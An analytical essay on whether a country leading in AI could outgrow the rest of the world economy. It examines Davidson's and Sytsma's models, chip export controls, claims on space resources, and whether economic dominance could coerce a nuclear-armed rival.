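The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, or about a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If it grew 10 log points (roughly 10 percentage points) a year faster than everyone else, that ratio would grow by a factor of e^(0.1t) after t years. The United States would produce half of world output once the ratio had tripled, which would take ln 3 / 0.1, or about 11 years. It would produce 90 per cent once the ratio had risen 27-fold, which would take about 33 years.

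A gap of 10 points would be extraordinary, since even in its fastest decades China outgrew the rest of the world by only about seven points a year. Much smaller gaps still matter if they last. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025. Growing about 1.8 log points a year more slowly than the rest of the world was enough to cause that fall.

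Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on a large gap in growth rates. If the United States grew at 30 per cent a year for ten years and everyone else at 3 per cent, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 77 per cent. If everyone else grew at 25 per cent, the US share would reach only 33 per cent.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, tentatively argues that a country's lead could widen by itself. Today, he says, output in a typical country doubles about every 30 years, and a country can't use its extra output to make more workers. After AGI, it could spend that output on AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to buy more AI and robots. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect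 AGI to speed up growth this much.

He illustrates the idea with a simple equation for a country that neither trades nor copies:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the country's starting output, and k is the same constant for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as big has twice the growth rate. The table shows two countries with starting outputs of 60 and 40, with k set to 0.001.

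| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

The follower stays 8.3 years behind the leader on the same path, but the leader's output becomes a larger multiple of the follower's as growth speeds up. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy starts 50 per cent bigger, which is a 14-year lead at 3 per cent growth. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the follower's.

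The equation can't hold forever, because it makes the leader's output infinite after 16.7 years. Davidson expects growth to stop when technology reaches its limits. The followers would then catch up, unless the leader had already made its advantage permanent, for instance by claiming the resources of space.

### Why the biggest economy might not win

Countries trade, so an economy's own size doesn't decide how fast it grows. If the United States had 25 per cent of output and the countries producing the other 75 per cent traded freely with each other, they would together form the larger economy. With the same k, the American share would fall to 10 per cent in ten years. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

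He thinks the United States and its allies already have a majority of world output. His figures are roughly 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the EU, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, a total of 50.5 per cent. Without Canada, the bloc would lose its majority, though other allies such as South Korea could make up the difference. The total also depends on using market exchange rates. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for local prices, the United States has about 15 per cent of world output and China about 20, and the same six members have little more than a third. Market exchange rates are a better guide to how many foreign machines a country can buy, but purchasing-power parity is a better guide to how much it can build at home, which would matter a great deal in a race to build robots.

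No country can make everything it needs. The United States can't produce advanced chips without ASML's machines, so if it stopped trading, its output would fall. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand this. If a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the total and would go on to outgrow the others. It could also threaten to stop trading to get a better deal, or cut its ties gradually. With output doubling every few weeks, he says, dominance would be worth a short slowdown.

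This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output, and its output falls to a third of its previous level while everyone else's falls to a half. The two sides would then have equal output. The followers could lose less than the leader because they would still have one another's suppliers.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to other countries. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades, and rivals could buy the leader's robots and take them apart. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their best technology abroad. A government that blocked these sales would make its country poorer now in exchange for a larger share of world output later.

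Davidson also expects AGI to spread because thinking is only one of the things an economy needs. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could make a great deal of money by having its AI direct German workers in German factories. If those factories made robots, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several American companies were competing for the work, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

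Kokotajlo disagrees with Davidson about how much followers could copy, because he thinks most copies would be obsolete before they were finished. Davidson answers that the rapid improvement in AI software would eventually slow down, after which other countries would have AI about as good as the leader's. If the build-up of factories and robots still had years to go, those countries would have time to catch up.

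The dispute is therefore mostly about how much the leader could build while it was alone. Suppose the United States starts with 25 per cent of world output and has a six-month head start during which no other country grows. It would finish with 32 per cent if its output doubled once a year, 57 per cent if it doubled every three months, and 96 per cent if it doubled every month. To pass half, it would need to double about every 3.8 months. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he thinks doubling in weeks may eventually be possible. If it doubled once a year, a lead as short as today's would leave the United States well below half of world output.

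After a bloc outgrows the rest of the world, a majority within it could outgrow the other members in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. But America's allies would have reason to worry, because the United States has almost half the output of the bloc he describes and could outgrow them too with a little extra growth.

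### Would anyone block diffusion?

Davidson concludes that the country that led in AI could probably outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would make that effort on its own, because its companies would lobby against it and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power could also outgrow the world, because it could use obedient AI to control the whole economy.

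Recent American policy points towards both spreading AI and restricting it. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the Trump administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports", which would spread the technology. But Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that when Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026, every organisation on the list of users was American. When the company wanted to expand access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Later, in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, the government used export controls that in effect cut off the rest of the world from another model, Claude Fable 5.

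These restrictions were meant for security and were much weaker than what Davidson has in mind. But Leicht thinks a lag of two months could compound, since in fields such as finance and hacking the better AI wins even if the worse one is very good. He also worries that countries without their own leading AI will shut out American systems to protect local firms. That would have some of the same effect as the leader blocking their access, and they would fall further behind and have less and less to sell.

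A company might find blocking easier than a country would, because it can choose its own trades. Davidson considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, in nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. He thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible if the government doesn't step in.

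### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

Davidson argues that the United States could produce more than half of world output by itself, based on a comparison with Britain, whose share he says rose eightfold, from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. American output is now a third of everyone else's. Multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent of the world total. The same calculation for China, which he puts at a fifth of world output, gives two-thirds. Strictly, the eightfold rise was in Britain's share. The ratio of its output to everyone else's rose 8.6-fold, which would give the United States 74 per cent.

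However, those 400 years include more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share at 2.9 per cent in 1700, 5.2 per cent in 1820 and 9.0 per cent in 1870. The result for the United States depends heavily on the starting date.

| Period | Britain's share of world output | Rise in the ratio of British output to the rest | American share after the same rise |
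|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1900 | 1% to 8% | 8.6 times | 74% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3 times | 52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.8 times | 38% |

The earliest figures are the least reliable. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, notes that Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contained much "guesstimation". If Britain's share in 1500 was 1.5 per cent rather than 1, it rose little more than fivefold, not eightfold.

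The whole industrialising West is a better precedent for Davidson's bloc. Maddison's tables, which Silicon Canals summarises, put Western Europe at 23.6 per cent of world output in 1820, and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand at 1.9 per cent. By 1913 the shares were 33.5 and 21.7 per cent. The combined share rose from about a quarter to 55 per cent, roughly the climb the United States would have to make now. This took 93 years, with the West growing on average about 1.4 log points a year faster than the rest of the world. Mass migration and new farmland helped the Western countries, and Asia's share fell partly because of war and colonial rule.

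Britain industrialised first and tried to keep its methods secret, but it never came close to producing half of world output. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had worked in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America having memorised the designs, and within two years he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Britain's share had peaked by about 1870, as the United States and Germany caught up.

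AI could break this pattern because growth could be so much faster. Britain couldn't manufacture more workers, and foreigners had most of a century to copy its machines. But if AI adds only a few percentage points to annual growth, the nineteenth century is a reasonable guide. In that case, a group of countries could pull ahead of the rest while the first of them loses its lead within the group.

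### What the growth forecasts imply

RAND's best-known number on AGI and growth, a difference of 3.8 percentage points a year, compares two scenarios for the same economy, though it is easy to mistake for a gap between countries. It comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which ran a growth model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045. In one scenario, AI is only a tool that helps people work, and the economy grows at 2.0 per cent a year. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers and copy themselves, and the economy grows at 5.8 per cent. With no AI, it grows at 1.8 per cent. The 3.8-point difference is an average raised by a few simulations with explosive growth, and the median difference is 2.6 points.

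Sytsma's model covers only one economy, so it has no trade, copying or rivalry between countries. If only the United States had agents and grew at 5.8 per cent while everyone else grew at 2.0, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 41 per cent by 2045. At 4.6 per cent, the median growth rate for agents, its share would reach 36 per cent. If every country had agents, the American share wouldn't change.

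Other forecasts range much more widely. The Council of Economic Advisers cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent after ten years, and Goldman Sachs, which expects a 7 per cent rise in world output. The highest figure in a study by Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements is 45 per cent over ten years. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human job, the economy grows by 45 per cent a year.

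Economists who have studied automation closely tend to be near the low end. According to Coey's summary in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) finds that AI raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. In its fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this and predicts at least 30 per cent by then, because its author expects automation sooner.

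The next table converts these forecasts into shares of world output for a country that starts with 25 per cent. The first column of results assumes that none of the extra growth reaches other countries, and the second assumes that they get half of it. The rows that give yearly growth assume that other countries would otherwise grow at 3 per cent a year, except Sytsma's row, which keeps the 2 per cent from the tool scenario.

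| Forecast for the leader | Growth gap if the others get none of the extra growth (log points a year) | Leader's share after ten years, others get none | Leader's share after ten years, others get half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 1.6% higher output | 0.2 | 25% | 25% |
| Goldman Sachs, 7% higher output | 0.7 | 26% | 26% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 45% higher output | 3.7 | 33% | 29% |
| Sytsma, 5.8% a year | 3.7 | 32% | 29% |
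| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, 13% a year | 9.3 | 46% | 35% |
| Bayesian Investor, 30% a year | 23 | 77% | 52% |
| Hanson, 45% a year | 34 | 91% | 65% |

None of these forecasts is about one country pulling ahead, and several are for the whole world. The shares in the table are therefore close to the largest a leader could reach under each forecast. The leader reaches a majority within ten years only under the two most extreme forecasts.

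### Bottlenecks

The disagreement between estimates of 4 per cent in total and 30 per cent a year is largely about weak links, which are tasks that hold up everything else if nobody can do them faster. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, all of it necessary. If AI does 50 of those hours instantly, people can make twice as much. If it does 90, they can make ten times as much, and if it does 99, a hundred times. Spread over 20 years, these gains would add about 3.5, 12 and 23 log points a year to growth, so most of the explosive growth comes from automating the last few hours.

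Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Sytsma's simulations show a similar pattern in research. Economies where AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained very little, while those where agents made up at least 90 per cent were growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than in the tool scenario by 2045.

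Economists have proposed different last weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it is checking the AI's work. Even if AI did 99 per cent of tasks, the remaining 1 per cent, human oversight, would prevent a growth explosion. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) identifies it as physical work that may be impossible, or just very expensive, to automate. Neither bottleneck has to be permanent. A literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

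AI research has its own bottlenecks, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgement, chips for experiments, chips for training, and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI progress can keep accelerating only if AI gets cheaper to run as well as more capable, because lower running costs allow more automated researchers. If either kind of progress becomes too hard, growth slows and the leader's advantage stops widening.

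Because of weak links, the same lead in automation matters more as less of the work needs people. A country that has automated 50 of the 100 hours can produce only 8 per cent more than one that has automated 46, but a country that has automated 99 can produce five times as much as one that has automated 95. A leader would therefore gain most by being ahead when the last tasks are automated, and it would have to stay ahead through all the years before that, when followers have the most time to copy.

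If the last tasks to be automated are physical, the advantage goes to whichever country has the most factories and the workers who know how to run them, and China manufactures more than any other country. The United States could lead in AI and still need Chinese or German factories to turn that lead into output.

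## When an early lead becomes permanent

A country that automates the last tasks first could still lose its lead if its rivals copied it quickly. The lead will last only if being ahead helps the leader more than copying helps everyone else. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), the RAND economist behind the 3.8-point growth figure, works out when that would be true. His title refers to a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He doesn't claim the lead must be permanent, since a large enough shock could still reverse it.

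### Three gaps that widen each other

Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap in how much of their work AI does, and the hardware gap in the chips, data centres and electricity they have for running it.

The leader's advantages in AI quality, use and hardware tend to shrink as the follower copies its AI, learns to use it and builds its own data centres. But these advantages also reinforce each other. Using AI more gives the leader more data and experience for improving it. Better AI is worth using for more tasks, and the extra income from that use can pay for more hardware.

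If both blocs have plenty of hardware, two equations describe what happens after the initial head start:

yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap. The terms λx and λz are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves, so they are normally negative. A λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. The gaps grow without limit if

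βρ > λxλz

The product of the two feedbacks must exceed the product of the two closing rates. If both closing rates are −0.2, the product of the feedbacks must exceed 0.04. The table gives three examples in which the leader starts with twice the follower's income, the technology and deployment gaps are equal, and investment responds quickly.

| β and ρ (each) | Product | Leader's income after 10 years | After 20 years |
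|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.3 times the follower's | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 6.6 times | 167 times |

The income ratio in the last row grows so fast because the gaps are in logarithms. Each time the gap doubles, the income ratio is squared, so a leader that was twice as rich becomes four times as rich, then 16 times. Raising each feedback from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore turns a steady lead into near-total dominance. Nobody has measured either feedback, and Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent.

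He describes a second loop for when hardware is scarce. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader's extra income lets it buy hardware faster than the follower can. The condition is βμ > λx(λh + μ), where λh is the closing rate of the hardware gap and μ is how strongly a lead in income turns into hardware. If both closing rates are −0.2 and β is 1, the highest value he considers, μ must exceed about 0.033. On his scale, that means spending roughly 3 per cent of GDP a year on AI hardware. World spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4 per cent of GDP.

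In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap can widen without either loop. This happens when λx is positive, meaning that better AI directly speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh the catch-up from copying.

### The simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the parameters at random. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, deployment and hardware, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. With that lead, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's GDP on it every year.

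| Head start | Lead fades, fast / slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the gap was unstable but didn't reach 100-fold. After 20 years the leader in these runs was on average about 30 per cent richer than the follower, which is much less than the difference in income per person between many rich countries today.

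A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. Leads of three months and of two years both grow if the feedbacks are strong enough and disappear if they are too weak. A government deciding whether to race would therefore learn more by measuring the feedbacks than by measuring its lead.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. Another 80 got there through the hardware loop. Only two relied on the loop between technology and deployment, because deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage first. The newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. It describes the runs without an explosion as reaching "permanent economic dominance", though a 20-year simulation can't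 show that the dominance is permanent.

### What the percentages depend on

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the draws assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself, and in his model all of those runs are unstable. The shares in the table depend on this choice of range and are not probabilities.

Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (about 78 per cent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5 per cent) reached one. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 20 per cent chance but accepted the rest of the model would expect a 100-fold gap about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent across all the simulations.

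The upper limit of 0.50 comes from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma uses four times, then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and, for simplicity, that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals copy it. The estimate is also for a period when only the leader has automated its research. In the simulations the feedback stays equally strong for 20 years, but a rival as close as China is now might automate its own research within a year.

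At the top of the range, a two-year head start would put the leader about seven times ahead in technology. The same advantage in deployment would multiply this lead, so the leader's income could be more than 50 times the follower's before any feedback began. Such runs are weak evidence about whether a small lead would grow.

To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader would also have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Only the two most extreme growth forecasts for AI come close to that. If one country had AI agents and grew at the rate in Sytsma's earlier model while the other used AI only as a tool, the gap after 20 years would be about twofold.

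In the model, AI can replace human workers completely. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, because human labour matters less and less once AI does most of the work. But the appendix only covers cases in which AI and people can replace each other fairly easily, and his formula gives a very different result when each needs the other. Suppose AI already supplies 100 times as much labour as people do. With an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) of 2, adding 10 per cent more AI raises the effective amount of labour by about 9 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase is only 0.1 per cent. In the second case, a large lead in deployment would be worth almost nothing until the leader had also automated the remaining human tasks.

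Trade barely appears in the model. Copying happens at a fixed rate, and there are no third countries that could sell the follower robots or refuse to sell the leader chipmaking machines. Sytsma acknowledges that if the leader exported AI-made goods, both sides might benefit and the follower might have less reason to build its own AI. He also notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at some very large size. The model leaves out sabotage and war, and it assumes that people keep control of their AI.

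If the economy is past a certain threshold, a lead can still become self-reinforcing without an intelligence explosion, and in principle a small lead is enough. It is not yet known whether the real economy is past that threshold.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

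| Policy | Strength | Gap prevented, intelligence explosion | Gap prevented, no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that is pulling ahead by accumulating hardware, though that result comes from only about 80 runs. It mostly fails against an intelligence explosion. In the explosion runs that still reached the 100-fold gap, even strong denial delayed it by an average of just 1.3 years. If the follower acted much earlier, strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the explosion runs.

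Sytsma concludes from this that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits the runs with an explosion better than the others. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while switching from weak to strong denial at the same starting point tripled the success rate.

In these tests the follower imposes the denial policy, so they are not evidence about American controls on chip sales to China. If the United States is the leader, China would be imposing the policy in the table. China has minerals it could withhold. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026, and that Beijing was threatening countermeasures against new American chip rules. China could also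 reimpose controls on rare earths, but that would wreck the trade truce between the two countries.

### Denying rivals chips and models

The United States is using export controls to try to stop a follower from catching up. In Sytsma's terms, the controls widen the hardware gap and slow the rate at which the technology gap closes, which also lowers the threshold for a self-reinforcing lead. Suppose the feedback strengths β and ρ are both 0.15, so their product is 0.0225. With both closing rates at −0.2, the threshold is 0.04 and the lead fades. If export controls cut the technology closing rate to −0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.02 and the lead would start to grow, but the gap would take about 85 years to double. Export controls can therefore make a lead self-reinforcing, but the feedbacks still have to be strong for the leader to become dominant within a few decades.

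Real controls have also been much less steady than the simulated ones, which last until year 20. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, loosened the policy for certain chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now it would judge them case by case. The conditions included a laboratory test of every shipment and a list of remote users in China and several other countries. According to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of the bureau pressed staff to approve sales of one of Nvidia's chips faster.

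In November 2026 the US tightened its policy again to close a gap that had let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on chips they couldn't buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

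Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China or about 20 other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than companies use to train leading models. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of smuggling. The rule also formally scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls that nobody had enforced.

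Enforcement is the weak point of US export controls on chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The post is weak evidence on its own.

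After four years of chip export controls, the best Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Nobody knows how close China would be without the controls, so the small gap doesn't show that they failed. They could also matter more later, because once AI does the research, a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers.

A leader that wanted to lock in its advantage would have to withhold its models as well as chips, and give up sales that help pay for its research. Davidson adds in his Forethought article that a ban on selling AI services abroad could shift that business to Chinese AI companies, which would then gain users, revenue and the experience that comes with wide use.

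Sytsma's newsletter summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that controls on leading models and chips may be "necessary but not sufficient", since China could gain an advantage by deploying slightly worse AI widely and building extensive infrastructure. This is plausible given China's manufacturing record, but his simulations give it little support because only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached a 100-fold gap without an intelligence explosion.

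### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's other way to make a lead last is to claim unowned resources, mostly in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest would control more than 99.9 per cent of the solar system's resources, and he thinks it could then plausibly claim those beyond it.

Reaching new resources first might not make a country dominant. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only about 60 per cent of them, especially if others saw what was coming and hurried to claim their own. It would get a larger share only if arriving first let it shut everyone else out, and Forethought leaves open whether it would.

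Space resources are better at preserving a lead once growth stops and poorer countries start to catch up. If a country claimed 90 per cent of the solar system while it had 90 per cent of world output, the others could copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the solar system's energy. Space is therefore important to the claim that the winner's advantage would be permanent, but this route depends on the winner having already outgrown everyone else.

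Going into space would also be a late step. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Energy use could double ten times and still be less than an eighth of that sunlight. Those doublings would take ten years at one a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the growth of physical capital soon after AGI. Countries might go into space sooner to avoid covering their land with solar panels, but a shortage of energy on Earth wouldn't force them to.

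Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a path to dominance that wouldn't break any international norms, but claiming the solar system would break one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined, bars states from appropriating space by claim, use or occupation. A state can leave the treaty with a year's notice, and a dominant state might ignore it, but either choice would warn its rivals.

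### The rival's arsenal

An economic lead doesn't remove a rival's nuclear weapons. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can compel others by force, and he leaves open whether it would lead to military or political dominance. The follower's income can keep growing while its share of the total shrinks, so it may still be able to maintain the missiles it already has.

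Export controls don't disarm anyone either, because existing nuclear forces don't run on advanced AI chips. By keeping a rival's AI further behind, they could give the leader more time to disarm the rival by other means, but the rival could keep building warheads without advanced AI. At its recent rate of about 80 warheads a year, China would add about 800 in the ten years that the typical explosion run takes to reach a 100-fold gap.

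A country that could build power stations around the Sun could probably also build the tens of thousands of interceptors needed to defend against China's silo-based missiles. Until it had built them, its factories and launch sites on Earth would be within range of those missiles.

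## Whether wealth can dominate a nuclear-armed state

Suppose the leader's economy has grown until it produces 80 per cent of world output and its nuclear-armed rival produces 8 per cent, but the rival could still destroy the leader's cities in retaliation for any attack. The leader could outbid the rival for almost any ally, scientist or shipload of minerals. Whether it could also make the rival's government obey depends on threats and bargaining, and there are about 80 years of evidence on both.

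### Deterring and compelling

Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of the Cold War theory of nuclear threats, separated deterrence from compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence uses a threat to stop another state from acting, while compellence uses one to make it act or give up something it already has. A state can deter by drawing a line and waiting, but to compel, it has to set a deadline, and the target has to give in publicly without knowing whether a bigger demand will follow.

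In this scenario the rival has an easier task than the leader, because it only has to deter attempts to take its government, territory and weapons, and it can do that by threatening to retaliate. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy says that between nuclear states the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power. The side that cares more about the outcome will run a greater risk of nuclear war and is more likely to get its way. He gives the example of Russia, whose economy he puts at about a fifteenth the size of America's. The United States still has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russians care about most.

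The size of the demand matters because it affects how much risk of war each side should accept. Suppose each side would lose 100 units of whatever it values in a nuclear war. A government that values the thing in dispute at 5 units should accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war to get it, and the side with the lower limit backs down first. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the leader demands | Worth to the leader | Worth to the rival | Leader's limit | Leader's limit if it could halve its losses | Rival's limit |
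|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better trade terms | 5 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| A disputed island | 5 | 8 | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| A new government in the rival's capital | 5 | 90 | 5% | 10% | 90% |

The leader gets its trade terms but not the change of government, and halving its own losses only changes who gets the island. Real governments don't know these numbers and they bluff, so a crisis could go wrong in any row. The table doesn't include the leader's wealth, which would matter if it funded defences that reduced the leader's losses, or payments that reduced what the rival would lose by giving way.

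### What nuclear threats have achieved

In *Standoffs* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others, using 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for challengers without them. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength and what was at stake, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant, so the data don't show that nuclear weapons made threats more or less effective.

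They attribute this to the limits of nuclear weapons. A bomb can destroy a city but can't seize a province or rescue hostages. A state that used one to win a dispute would turn much of the world against it, and its survival is rarely at stake. In 1968, 1975 and 1979, North Korea, Cambodia and Iran all refused American demands to release captured ships or hostages, though none had nuclear weapons and all could have complied with little harm to their security.

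One objection is that powerful states may ask for more, so similar success rates can hide unequal gains. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, imagines strong states that demand 90 per cent of something and weak states that demand 30 per cent, each succeeding half the time. The strong states get three times as much on average. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for larger demands and found that nuclear states made demands about territory or leadership 51 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for other states. Those categories are a crude measure of how much a state asked for, though. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, raises the further problem that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build the bomb.

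Their data are also a poor match for the scenario. Of the 40 or so failed threats by nuclear states that they list, only four were aimed at another nuclear state. The Soviet Union made three against China, and India made one against Pakistan. So their study is mostly about nuclear states failing to coerce states without nuclear weapons. It would be odd if wealth worked better against a state that could hit back, but the data don't test that.

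Matthew Kroenig, the best-known defender of nuclear superiority, looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. In a Duck of Minerva post, he argues that a state with a superior arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk, even if its opponent has a secure second strike.

Critics doubt that Kroenig measured coercion. In 1964 Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to free hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset he used records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls his theory incoherent and its historical evidence selective.

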